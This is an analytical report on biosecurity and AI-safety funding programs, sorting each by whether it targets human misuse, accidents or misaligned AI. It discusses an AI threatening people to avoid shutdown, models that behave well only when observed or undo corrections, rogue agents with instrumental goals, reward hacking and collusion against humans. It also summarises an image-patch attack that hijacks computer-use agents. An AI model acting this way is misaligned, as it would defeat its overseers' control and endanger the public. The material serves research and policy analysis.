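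Coefficient Giving's spring 2026 *Request for Proposals: Biosecurity* offers money to reduce the risk of "terrorists, states, or AI agents" acquiring powerful biological weapons. An AI agent might be acting for a criminal, but the accompanying announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2026) warns separately that AI could help bad actors and that AI systems "may themselves leverage biotechnology in harmful ways". The program therefore belongs under both human misuse and misaligned autonomous AI.

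The suggested projects are much less balanced. The phrase about AI agents introduces the part of the call on technical safeguards and governance. Applicants might test whether models can assist experts, whether a well-resourced group could get around AI companies' safeguards, or whether classifiers can tell honest users from harmful ones. In each case the attacker is a person, so the threat tested would be human misuse. Respirators and clean air would work just as well against an AI attacker, but the part of the call on them covers respiratory pandemics and mirror bacteria without mentioning one.

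Snyder-Beattie's reasoning may explain the mismatch. His *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* sets AI aside as an actor and divides the remaining risk among well-intentioned accidents, state weapons programs and non-state groups. He assigns about 5% to accidents and the majority to non-state groups, because many people might want to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. He therefore prioritizes DNA screening, safeguards on AI models and intelligence work. Yet he writes that AIs as bad actors form a separate category that "might end up dominating" all the others. If they did, priorities based on human attackers would need to be reconsidered. He told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that most of his program's budget went to prevention.

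A reader who wants stronger evidence than a phrase in a call could drop Coefficient Giving from the misaligned class until it publishes a grant aimed at an AI attacker. A funder's grantees don't necessarily name the same threat it does. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, has made its own call for research on detection, *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*. The call covers outbreaks of natural, accidental or deliberate origin and doesn't tie the deliberate ones to AI, so it counts as unspecified.

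The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, focuses on human misuse. Its *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* calls for an international effort to "prevent misuse" of AI in biology. NTI has also run tabletop exercises with the Munich Security Conference, in which senior leaders work through an imagined biological crisis. It discusses these exercises in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Preventing Catastrophic Bioterrorism* as part of its work on gaps in international governance.

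Some of NTI's work depends on the attacker being human. NTI advises research funders to review proposals for the risk of accidental infection and deliberate misuse before any work begins. This review can catch a careless laboratory or a suspicious applicant, but it would not cover an AI that never applied for a grant. NTI also founded the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which develops tools and standards for screening DNA orders. The table below puts NTI and IBBIS in one entry, though a reader could reasonably count them separately.

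The count excludes Sentinel Bio because the laboratory study it is funding with the Frontier Model Forum is too little evidence to classify its whole portfolio. CEPI's mission covers epidemic and pandemic threats in general, including the Ebola outbreak under way in May 2026. CEPI counts as unspecified under the classification rules because developing vaccines quickly doesn't imply any particular attacker.

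OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense offers free access to GPT-Rosalind instead of grants. CEPI has access, as does Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and tests possible medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen enzymes for treatments and study new biological threats. OpenAI's May 2026 announcement did not specify whether the program was meant to counter human misuse or misaligned AI. The program now counts as a defense against human misuse because OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in June, describes it as one of the first parts of a plan to build defenses "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm".

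The June plan defines biological threats as natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate misuse. An AI that released a pathogen for its own ends doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories. OpenAI's safeguards for the program also assume human users. They include approval of institutions, monitoring and the power to withdraw access.

| Funder or program | Recent support | Threat it describes | Class |
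|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $150 million in 2026 | Terrorists, states and AI agents | Human misuse and misaligned autonomous AI |
| NTI and IBBIS | Guidance, exercises and screening tools | Misuse of AI in biology, bioterrorism and laboratory accidents | Human misuse |
| CEPI | Vaccine development | Epidemics and pandemics | Unspecified |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Free model access | Natural outbreaks, accidents and people who misuse AI | Human misuse |

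These programs are small beside general spending on pandemics, most of which is unrelated to AI. The Pandemic Fund (2026), an international fund that helps countries prepare for outbreaks, allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects in February. The US budget proposal for 2026 would have cut $361 million from BARDA, an agency that backs the development of medical countermeasures, according to *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay on biosecurity. The proposed cut is more than double what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 when it published its total.

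### Whether biodefense closes a route to AI takeover

Contagious biological weapons are risky for most human attackers because the disease may spread to their own people. Snyder-Beattie considers this a strong argument against a government using one. Wiblin pointed out in their interview that an AI can't catch a disease. He added that an AI might not need to release anything, since a credible threat could be enough to stop people from shutting it down.

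Snyder-Beattie answered that defenses such as respirators could help through "deterrence by denial", by making biological weapons "less appealing for future AI systems". At least one major funder's head of biosecurity has therefore said that biodefense could partly block a route to AI takeover. He cautiously called this an interesting argument for measures he already supported.

Deterrence by punishment works only on attackers who fear prison or retaliation, while deterrence by denial works on any attacker that avoids plans likely to fail, as a capable AI probably would. RAND also presents public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Axios, but RAND has human attackers in mind, from "lone wolves to state-backed actors".

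The idea matters more to Snyder-Beattie's overall view than his brief answer suggests. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, he writes that a disease is unlikely to kill everyone directly. He thinks most of the biological risk to humanity's survival probably comes from indirect routes, such as an epidemic so deadly that the survivors can't rebuild industry, or an AI using biological weapons to attempt a takeover. He finds the AI scenarios especially hard to rule out. If he is right, a respirator stockpile is partly a defense against misaligned AI, even though the call that would fund it doesn't describe it that way.

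In an interview quoted by Huie, the biologist Kevin Esvelt tells defenders to assume that the adversary is "smarter than you, better resourced than you" and has studied their defenses. Against such an adversary, he proposes putting physical barriers between people and pathogens. He was discussing terrorism, but his design rule would need little change to apply to an AI.

The most serious objection is that an AI capable of taking over would have other options. Buterin thinks it might also use hacking or persuasion, which respirators can't stop. The organizers of the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship concede that a misaligned superintelligence could make biodefense "irrelevant against far larger problems". They present their work as a hedge for an earlier period, perhaps 3 to 15 years from now, when AI can help cause a catastrophe but people can't yet protect whole populations.

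In reply to the idea that an AI would simply win, a commenter on Snyder-Beattie's second essay suggests that an AI that expects its developers to replace it within a year might attempt a takeover early, with poor odds. Defenses that make one method less likely to succeed could then matter a great deal, because the AI might give up or choose a slower method that people are more likely to notice. The same defenses would add little against an AI that is confident of winning in several ways.

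The length of the vulnerable period is another difficulty. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that people would face the least biological risk if AI moved very quickly from speeding up biology to controlling everything. But a quick transition would leave little time to stockpile respirators or solve alignment, so takeover risk would be at its highest. The defenses are more likely to help if progress is slower or if funders build them beforehand. The fellowship's organizers cite an estimate that fewer than 30 people may be working specifically on these layered defenses.

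Taking an AI attacker seriously would also affect which defenses funders buy. Identity checks and refusals of dangerous requests would lose much of their value, while comparing DNA sequences, detecting outbreaks and blocking transmission would keep most of theirs. Funders would also have to consider how far each defense relies on AI. Rosalind Biodefense puts a model at the center of vaccine research and outbreak planning, and Snyder-Beattie suggests that an AI assistant might guide people through sealing and filtering their homes in an emergency. If people could no longer trust AI systems, that help might be unavailable or harmful, but they could still use a stockpiled respirator.

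## Protecting institutions that rely on AI: the UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants

Hospitals, banks and courts that build AI into their daily work may have no ready protection to fall back on if something goes wrong. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a grants program to make such institutions more resilient. It chose 20 projects on the harm that AI could do to society as more organizations adopt it. Most concern accidents, about a quarter concern people who attack or misuse AI, and none is clearly aimed at an AI that resists human control.

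### What systemic safety means

AISI defines systemic AI safety as work on the broader risks to society from the use of AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". Its guide for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, uses the problem of false information to illustrate the difference. The call covered work to help people trust legitimate content even when AI output is often unreliable, but not work to train a model to give more accurate answers.

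This kind of research could protect a hospital. Suppose, for example, that 40 hospitals use the same AI model to summarize patient records, and an update makes it leave out a drug allergy in one summary out of 2,000. If each hospital produces 100 summaries a day, the model makes two of these errors a day across the group. But a single hospital gets one only about every 20 days, so its staff may think it was a one-off.

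A researcher who traced the error could propose several changes that don't require a better model. The hospitals could train clinicians to check allergies against the original record, and could pool their error reports so that somebody sees the pattern. A regulator could require the supplier to test updates before release. Engineers could have the software copy allergies directly from the record, so that the model never rewrites them. The same approach applies to a court that relies on an AI summary of evidence or a bank whose trading agents react to one another.

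### The call and the selection

The call opened on October 15, 2024. The government's announcement, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, listed dangers including deepfakes, misinformation, cyberattacks and AI systems that fail unexpectedly, for example in finance. The program as a whole therefore addresses both human misuse and accidents or system failures.

Some of the suggested topics came closer to misaligned AI. AISI proposed research on identifiers for AI agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It asked what threats agents pose that developers couldn't deal with before release, and how situational awareness and self-modification would affect the way agents interact. A model with situational awareness understands its own circumstances, perhaps including whether somebody is testing it, so it could behave well only when it is being watched. A model that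 can modify itself might undo its developers' corrections.

AISI didn't describe an agent doing either of these things against anyone's wishes, so under the classification rules the call doesn't count as naming misaligned autonomous AI. A reader could argue that the call implies this threat strongly enough to count, but putting the program in that class would still require a funded project tied to that danger.

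The call also asked applicants to look two to five years ahead, and AISI was less interested in highly advanced abilities that might take much longer to develop. Counted from October 2024, that period began in October 2026, shortly after the incident with the Mythos 5 agent in July 2026.

According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, which announced the awards in April 2025, more than 300 groups applied. Over 150 external reviewers cut the list to 82, and an expert panel assessed those for merit and potential impact. AISI then chose 20 for seed grants of up to £200,000 each. It had warned in *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, its answers to applicants' questions, that it might choose the shortlist partly at random, so the final selection is imperfect evidence of which threats AISI considered most important.

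### The 20 projects

AISI published a title for each project and short descriptions of seven focus areas, but didn't say which projects belong to which area. The table matches projects to areas by subject and uses the researchers' own descriptions where they have published any. Most titles are shortened.

| Project | Lead organization | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI agents that operate computers | University of Oxford | Human misuse | The team looks for ways to attack the agents |
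| Confidential AI processing (C3Infer) | Imperial College London | Human misuse | Confidentiality protects data from someone who wants it |
| Locating people from photographs (PRIV-LOC) | University of Southampton | Human misuse | Stalking and surveillance |
| AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Alan Turing Institute | Human misuse and accident | People exploit AI-generated content, and chatbots make errors |
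| AI agents that check information | University of Oxford | Human misuse and accident | The focus area covers deliberate and mistaken falsehoods |
| AI guide for investment strategies (AEGIS) | University of Edinburgh | Accident | Failures in finance |
| AI agents in competitive and cooperative games | University of Edinburgh | Accident | Collusion that nobody designed |
| Cooperation in systems of generative agents | King's College London | Accident | Unplanned behavior among agents |
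| Skills for working with AI-controlled machines | King's College London | Accident | Automation may weaken operators' skills |
| Learning from AI safety incidents | University of Nottingham | Accident | Response to AI failures |
| Oversight of language models in clinics (CLIO) | Newton's Tree | Accident | Failures in health care |
| AI agents in judicial decisions | Ulster University | Accident | Failures in law |
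| AI in high-hazard environments (SAFEHAZ) | Health and Safety Executive | Accident | Failures in dangerous industries |
| AI and hard choices | University of Oxford | Accident | Poor advice on major decisions |
| Synthetic data for self-driving vehicles | Coventry University | Accident | Failures in transport |
| Safety of AI in the public sector | University of Cambridge | Unspecified | "Adoption risks" with no stated cause |
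| Resilience and accountability (BRA(AI)N) | University of East Anglia | Unspecified | No threat in the title |
| Work for AI Safety (WAIS) | Queen Mary University of London | Unspecified | Only "AI risk" |
| AI in smart wearables (WearAI) | University of Glasgow | Unspecified | Privacy harm from an unnamed source |
| Cooperation among AI agents in telecoms | University of Leeds | Unspecified | Could be error, attack or defiance |

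Twelve projects concern accidents and five concern human misuse, with two counted under both. Five are unspecified.

Five projects have titles about how agents act or make decisions, but their descriptions don't support reading them as work on AI systems that misbehave. The Oxford project on computer-operating agents is about attacks from outside. AISI describes its work on interacting agents as research into behavior that emerges "without designer intent", a description that covers the Edinburgh games and probably the King's College study of cooperation. The telecoms project has no stated threat, and the one on hard choices deals with bad advice.

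The Nottingham project could easily be classified differently, since the Foresight Institute's incident database was counted as unspecified because an incident can have any cause. However, AISI wants practitioners to be able to respond to "AI-related failures". The project's leader, Macrae, had also argued in an earlier article, *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, that AI needs something like air crash investigation. The article's examples are biased diagnostic systems and self-driving vehicles with hidden weaknesses in perception.

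Several other entries are classified as accidents based on matching their titles to a focus area. Without those matches, they would be classified as unspecified, and the list would still show no project on misaligned AI.

### Collusion, bad advice and resistance

"AI and hard choices" looks like the project most directly aimed at misaligned AI, because AISI wants research that leads to "safer and more aligned choices". The roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang lead the project. In Chang's account, two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. Two careers may be on a par for someone choosing between them, and a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't settle the choice. An AI that always ranks the options would give that person false certainty.

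Hawes says in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* that people increasingly use AI for life-changing decisions, although these systems aren't built to handle the nuances of such decisions. The team wants to build decision support that reflects human priorities. It is addressing AI that understands people's values poorly, whereas a misaligned AI in the sense used here might understand those values well and pursue something else.

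The work on interacting agents needs a similar distinction. Collusion that nobody designed counts as an accident unless the agents hide it or defy an order to stop. To test for resistance, an experiment would have to forbid or at least monitor the cooperation and check whether the agents comply. AISI's descriptions of the funded projects don't mention such a step.

### Agents that operate computers

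Adel Bibi's project at Oxford studies AI agents that send emails, make bank transfers and book travel on a user's behalf. Bibi told Oxford Robotics Institute that he plans to create new ways of evaluating these agents, identify where an attacker could reach them, and work toward certifying and defending them. The project's formal title lists the parts of the work as "Formulations, Evaluations, and Certification".

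For an agent that pays invoices, the formulation might be a rule that it must never send money to an account the user didn't approve. An evaluation would run the agent on many invoices, some of them hostile, and count how often it broke the rule. Certification would guarantee that the rule holds for a whole range of inputs, including ones nobody tried. ARIA's proofs have the same advantage over testing, but a guarantee is harder to get here because the agent's behavior comes from a trained model rather than a short program that a person can specify line by line.

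*MIP against Agent* (2025), a paper by Bibi and colleagues, is about one way to attack such agents, the malicious image patch (MIP). An agent of this type repeatedly looks at the screen and chooses a click or a keystroke. Attackers who can get a picture onto the screen can alter it so that the model reacts as they want, even though a person may notice nothing unusual. The agent could then act for the attacker during an ordinary task. Here a person hijacks the agent, so both the named threat and the tested threat are human misuse.

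The paper is probably connected to the grant. Its acknowledgments list a "UK AISI Fast Grant" as Bibi's funding, and the government's first notice of the program was titled *Systemic AI safety fast grants*. The paper dates from March 2025, a month before AISI announced the awards, so most of the work was probably done before the grant.

Whether the project would help against a misaligned agent depends on what the researchers certify. A guarantee that no altered picture can change the agent's actions would stop this kind of hijacking, but it wouldn't stop an agent that already intended harm, because that agent would act the same way with or without the picture. A guarantee that the agent can never pay an unapproved account would cover both cases.

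### Disinformation during security incidents

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied what happens to public information after attacks, riots and military strikes. The work was part of AISI's grants program, as Stockwell (2025) confirms in *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The final report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, appeared in February 2026.

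Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, describes how the team reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident to see how AI-driven falsehoods might develop in real time. The team identified at least 15 major international crises since July 2024 in which such falsehoods played a role.

*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) follows false content through three stages: creation, distribution and use by the public. After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, people used AI to create songs that urged listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer. When a car drove into the crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, fake accounts posted 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker, apparently to earn money from the attention. In the last stage,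 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that an uninvolved person was the confirmed killer of the US activist Charlie Kirk.

The songs and the fake accounts are human misuse, and Grok's answer was an accident. The website Channel3Now, which first published a false name for the Southport suspect, is harder to classify. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that the site came from a service that offers AI-generated content to people seeking passive income. The researchers found signs of minimal human editing. If the owner wanted advertising revenue and nobody checked the name, the falsehood was closer to an accident than an attack, although the business model made such an accident likely.

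The team's recommendations resemble the changes in the hospital example. The team wants the government to set thresholds for responding to AI-driven falsehoods and to agree in advance on how AI companies will share data. Chatbots would warn users that answers about an unfolding event may be unreliable. Schools, universities and the public would receive guidance on checking facts, and Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, would examine the advertising income that false stories earn.

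The evidence is stronger on how often AI appears in these crises than on how much harm it adds. Stockwell notes that a parliamentary inquiry into the Southport riots blamed a lack of factual information about the suspect, which let rumors spread. This could have happened without AI. Stockwell also said there was no evidence that AI had directly influenced an election result, and that AI tools produced only about 4–5% of the disinformation around the European elections (Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*).

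Stockwell also sees AI as part of the defense. In a test with 2,000 participants, conversations with a chatbot called DebunkBot reduced confidence in conspiracy theories by 20%, in some cases for up to two months. This defense works only if the chatbot argues for what is true, because a chatbot that pursued its own goals could use the same persuasive ability against the public.

PRIV-LOC, the Southampton project, has also published results. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) studies models that work out from visual clues where someone took a photo, and warns of stalking and surveillance. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide*, a later report from the project, explains that removing the location data from a photo no longer protects the person who shares it. The dangers it lists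 include discriminatory policing and the publication of someone's private details. In each of these cases, a person or organization uses the model as a tool.

### The missing second phase and later resilience work

The government put the whole fund at £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase and the rest for later ones. AISI told applicants that it would judge the seed grants partly on whether they identified promising directions for larger grants, which it called one of the main measures of success. But AISI's list of published posts included no second round as of October 26, 2026. It is unclear what happened to the other £4.5 million.

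Resilience funding continued in another form. In March 2025 AISI opened the Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security. A few months later, AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* introduced a Societal Resilience Team that monitors how people use advanced AI, advises the government on the risks and supports outside research through the fund. The team began with four priorities:

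- Critical overreliance, such as dependence on AI to manage energy grids or supply chains, is accident or system failure.
- Emotional dependence on AI companions falls under the same class, because it is harm from over-reliance, although AISI also worries that users could become easier to manipulate.
- Fraud and crime are human misuse.
- Financial instability, which could arise when many AI agents react to one another's trades, is accident or system failure.

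The institute's later work is similar. In March 2026 its resilience researchers published a study of 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to learn which tasks agents perform. AISI has also developed a way to measure how much AI models help with fraud, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on research that includes societal resilience.

AISI does study AI systems that act against human intent, but it lists that work under alignment, control and autonomy, apart from societal resilience, and funds outside alignment research through another grants program. This division makes sense for specialists, but it can leave hospitals and banks without research on what to do if an AI they already use begins to resist correction.

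After the July 2026 incident during cyber testing, AISI wrote that harm can come from capable agents working inside research environments or with privileged access, as well as from people who misuse public models (Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). An agent that manages a hospital's records or a bank's payments would also need privileged access.

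## Programs that name the AI system itself as the threat

The AI itself is the named threat in AISI's alignment grants, but not in its systemic safety grants. It is also the named threat in the OpenAI Foundation's model safety area, and it was in ARIA's original gatekeeper. Funders can respond to this threat by paying researchers to change the AI, or the system it runs in, so that it does what people intend. They can also assume that an AI has already escaped control and pay for ways to stop it and recover. Research on changing the AI receives tens of millions of pounds. The emergency work has so far produced plans and exercises.

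### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million to address the threat of misaligned autonomous AI. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned in Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". The project funds work to reduce "risks from misaligned AI systems", according to AISI's guide for applicants, *Our priority research areas*. The guide sets two challenges: designing AI systems that don't attempt actions that endanger collective security, and preventing such actions even if an AI attempts them.

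By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. By comparison, AISI's 20 systemic safety grants could total at most £4 million.

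Much of the money comes from outside the British government. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes also support the project, and Amazon Web Services contributed £5 million in cloud computing credits. Companies that build the most capable models therefore help pay for protection against them. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals for AISI.

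AISI describes three of the projects:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to judge how reliable information is and to make its reasoning easy for people to inspect. Its designers want to reduce the risk of deception and hidden agendas.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying which rules and incentives around an AI system would keep it both useful and safe.
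- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable, so that developers can steer it away from misaligned outcomes.

These projects are so varied that they aren't all tested against the same threat. The Stanford team, for instance, will test whether its training method works at a realistic scale, which doesn't require a hostile AI. More predictable training would also help prevent ordinary accidents.

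Like the systemic safety program, the Alignment Project has stopped after one round, at least for now. In February, AISI said applications for a second round would open in the summer, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also promised another round. But the project's home page, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now says applications are closed and a similar program is unlikely in 2026. The guide for applicants still gives the old summer date. AISI expects to run other academic grants.

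### DICE: military agents that might go rogue

DARPA named only human attackers in its AI Cyber Challenge. In a June 2026 call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), it also named a threat from AI agents that the US military might use. DARPA wants large groups of agents that can carry out long missions without a central planner or a person directing every action, while remaining under human control. The groups must withstand lost connections, false information, enemy interference and agents "going rogue by developing instrumental goals misaligned with mission".

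An instrumental goal is something a system pursues as a step toward another goal. For example, an agent assigned to watch a road needs power to do so, and might start hoarding power that other agents need more, even if nobody told it to and no enemy interfered.

Most groups of AI agents today depend on a central planner to assign the work, so the whole group can fail if the planner does. DARPA suggests an auction as one alternative. An agent that receives a mission bids for the part it can do and passes the rest to its neighbors, which do the same until every part is assigned. If an agent breaks down, the others auction its task again without replanning the whole mission.

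The arrangement has to work even if some agents lie. DARPA asks applicants how many compromised agents their design can tolerate, and whether it works equally well if an enemy took over an agent or the agent went rogue by itself. Suppose seven agents vote on whether a bridge is open. If two give false reports, the other five still produce the right answer, but if four do, the vote fails. The reason for the false reports doesn't change either result. This type of defense works the same way wherever the harmful intent came from, although the classification of the threat depends on that source.

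DICE will last 36 months. The first nine are for showing that a group of agents can work without a central planner, the next 15 for resisting adversaries, and the last 12 for making the group larger. The target rises from 500 agents exchanging 5,000 messages to 100,000 agents exchanging a million. At first, doubling the number of agents may quadruple the number of messages they need to plan and adapt. By the end, DARPA would like the number of messages only to double.

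A separate team will build the simulations and the agents for the trials. In the second and third phases, the competing teams' groups of agents will face each other. The designs must also keep individual agents in their assigned roles, at first without any attack and later for up to 10,000 reasoning steps under attack. DARPA limits these attacks to "manipulated context", meaning misleading or malicious information that reaches the agent. This part therefore tests human misuse, since the attacks are a form of hijacking. The call also requires groups to keep working when an agent goes rogue and acts strategically. If the evaluators include a rogue agent in a trial, they will probably have to design its goals themselves, so it would only imitate a misaligned AI.

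DARPA lists all three classes of threat for DICE: ordinary failures, enemy interference and rogue agents. A reader could object to counting DICE as defensive technology, because it would protect a military mission from the military's own agents and, if it succeeds, could let armed forces use many more autonomous agents than they can now.

### AI Forge

DARPA also runs AI Forge with the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The program pays university-led teams for short research projects and gives them access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power. *AI Forge*, the guide to the program's research challenges, explains that private industry neglects these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. The agencies drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from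 more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and they plan to update the guide every six months.

The research covers interpretability (understanding why an AI behaves as it does), control, and adversarial robustness. The threat is clearest in the control area, where one challenge is to confine AI agents within secure limits. DARPA tells researchers to assume that an agent may be untrustworthy because of "internal misalignment", meaning that its learned goals differ from what its operators intend. One application is preventing an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior" from causing physical or digital harm.

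The guide describes two ways an AI could acquire the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, developers reward something other than what they want. An agent rewarded for closing repair requests, for example, might close them without repairing anything. In goal misgeneralization, the AI learns a goal that works in training but fails in a new situation. An agent trained only in buildings where locked doors were faults might keep unlocking doors in a prison.

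Other challenges involve accidents, such as an agent inadvertently leaking classified data. Adversarial robustness usually means resistance to inputs an attacker has crafted, which would be human misuse. AI Forge therefore also falls under all three classes, though its main concern in the control area is the AI itself.

### Scaling Trust and other people's agents

An AI agent may serve its user faithfully and still endanger everyone else it deals with. ARIA's nearly £50 million Scaling Trust program is meant to let agents do business with one another safely. The program's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026) by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco, gives the example of a delivery vehicle whose agent pays residents' agents a small pollution fee to enter their street.

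A resident's agent would find out what the resident wants and which facts must stay private, negotiate a fee, choose a secure way to carry out the deal, and report back with evidence. Each side has a reason to cheat. The vehicle's agent might understate its emissions or try to learn when nobody is home. ARIA hopes that cryptography and secure hardware will let agents prove facts to each other without revealing anything else.

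ARIA treats other people's agents as possible adversaries. In its answers to applicants' questions, it says it wants agents to be secure in places "where other agents might be adversarial". The program offered up to £3 million per project, and its Innovate UK Business Connect notice also describes untrusted parties and an adversarial environment.

However, the adversary's intent would usually come from its owner. It is human misuse if a delivery company instructs its agent to lie about emissions. The agent may be misaligned if it lies on its own initiative to get a better price, but the residents would see the same false figure in both cases.

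ARIA leaves alignment to others and believes it can make progress "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". By alignment, it means that an agent faithfully represents its user's preferences, so an agent that merely misunderstood them would count as misaligned. Obadia and Greco also ask how to avoid loss of control when an agent receives or learns the wrong goal. They raise this question about the first of the four steps but expect to fund mostly the negotiation and security work. The problem does not appear in the titles of the nine initial projects in ARIA's *Funded projects*. Scaling Trust is therefore classed under human misuse alone, though a reader who gives more weight to the question about loss of control could also class it under misaligned AI.

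ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes the Arena, a physical site in the UK where the trials will take place. Agents there will run organizations in a small economy, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organizations, while red teams earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. According to the thesis, agents will receive one score for completing their tasks and another for respecting their security rules. A red team's agent will aim only to make another agent break those rules. People will give it that aim, so the trials also test defenses against human misuse.

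Obadia and Greco acknowledge that the program could increase the danger from misaligned AI, because agents that learn cryptography might use it to "collude and cartelise against humans". Schmidt Sciences cites ARIA's thesis in a call for research on large numbers of interacting agents. The call concerns risks that emerge from those interactions, which count by default as accidents or system failures.

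| Program | Resources | Named threat | Tested threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Misaligned autonomous AI | Differs by project |
| DICE | Multiple awards planned | All three classes | Drift from assigned roles and manipulated information, possibly also simulated rogue agents |
| AI Forge | Research projects with access to models and computing | All three classes | Differs by project |
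| Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Human misuse | Agents that red teams direct |

### A framework for regaining control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what a government should do if an uncontrolled AI is already spreading through its networks, when alignment research is of little use. Gruetzemacher adopts Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, which covers cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. Governments need a response plan for the first kind. For the second, they can only act beforehand, by changing the conditions that would make regaining control impossible.

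Gruetzemacher then separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, from accidental loss of control. Accidental loss can happen when AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, or when a society depends on AI too heavily to switch it off. In this report's terms, the adversarial cases are misaligned autonomous AI and the accidental ones are system failures.

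The two need different responses. Suppose thousands of trading agents react to one another and drain money from the banking system. Cutting the links between them stops the drain, because no agent is trying to keep it going. An automatic circuit-breaker can do this, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall in prices. Operators then investigate and reconnect the agents. If a circuit-breaker fails, Gruetzemacher wants it to leave the systems disconnected.

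Because an AI that resists would adapt to each measure, Gruetzemacher proposes a ladder of escalating measures, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy. Higher-ranking officials would have to authorize the more drastic measures, and each measure would stay in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone. He sorts the measures into three classes by how much they disrupt critical infrastructure.

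| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little disruption | Automatic shutoffs and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1: serious disruption | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks | Shutdown of networks and computing centers, with international coordination |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

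A government should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. If shutting down a region's networks would cost £5 billion, the shutdown makes sense once the AI threatens more than that much damage. If hospitals and shops had backup systems that reduced the cost to £1 billion, officials could justify acting much earlier.

An AI that has been stopped may still exist somewhere and start again once the networks are back on, so Gruetzemacher wants responders to eliminate the threat before they lift the restrictions. The restrictions do more damage the longer this takes.

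Gruetzemacher puts so much weight on resilience because of these drawbacks. One form of resilience keeps recovery possible however capable the AI becomes. For example, robots could need regular authorization from hardware that people control, and power plants could have physical shutdown controls that hackers cannot bypass. The other form helps people survive the emergency measures by stockpiling food and medicine and providing reserve power. Gruetzemacher argues that both would also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because its plans would be less likely to succeed. His argument resembles Snyder-Beattie's argument for respirators and is just as weak when applied to an AI that is confident of winning.

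Gruetzemacher warns policymakers that designing such protections only for human attackers is "unacceptable". A power plant secured against criminals and hostile states might still be vulnerable to a more capable AI. But he doesn't show how much extra protection stopping such an AI would require, and his examples of physical controls would also stop many human attackers.

The framework leaves out detection and verification, although the rest of it depends on them. An official who mistakes a rogue AI for a malfunction might reconnect it too early, and one who mistakes a malfunction for a rogue AI might shut down a country's networks unnecessarily. Gruetzemacher concedes that telling the two apart in time is an important problem he hasn't solved. He also acknowledges that no country alone could contain a widely distributed AI.

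### Who paid for the emergency plans

RAND has produced several of the earlier studies. One of them, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), finds that governments and companies lack a shared definition of loss of control and clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. It recommends agreeing on warning signs, holding regular exercises and having developers prepare containment measures in advance.

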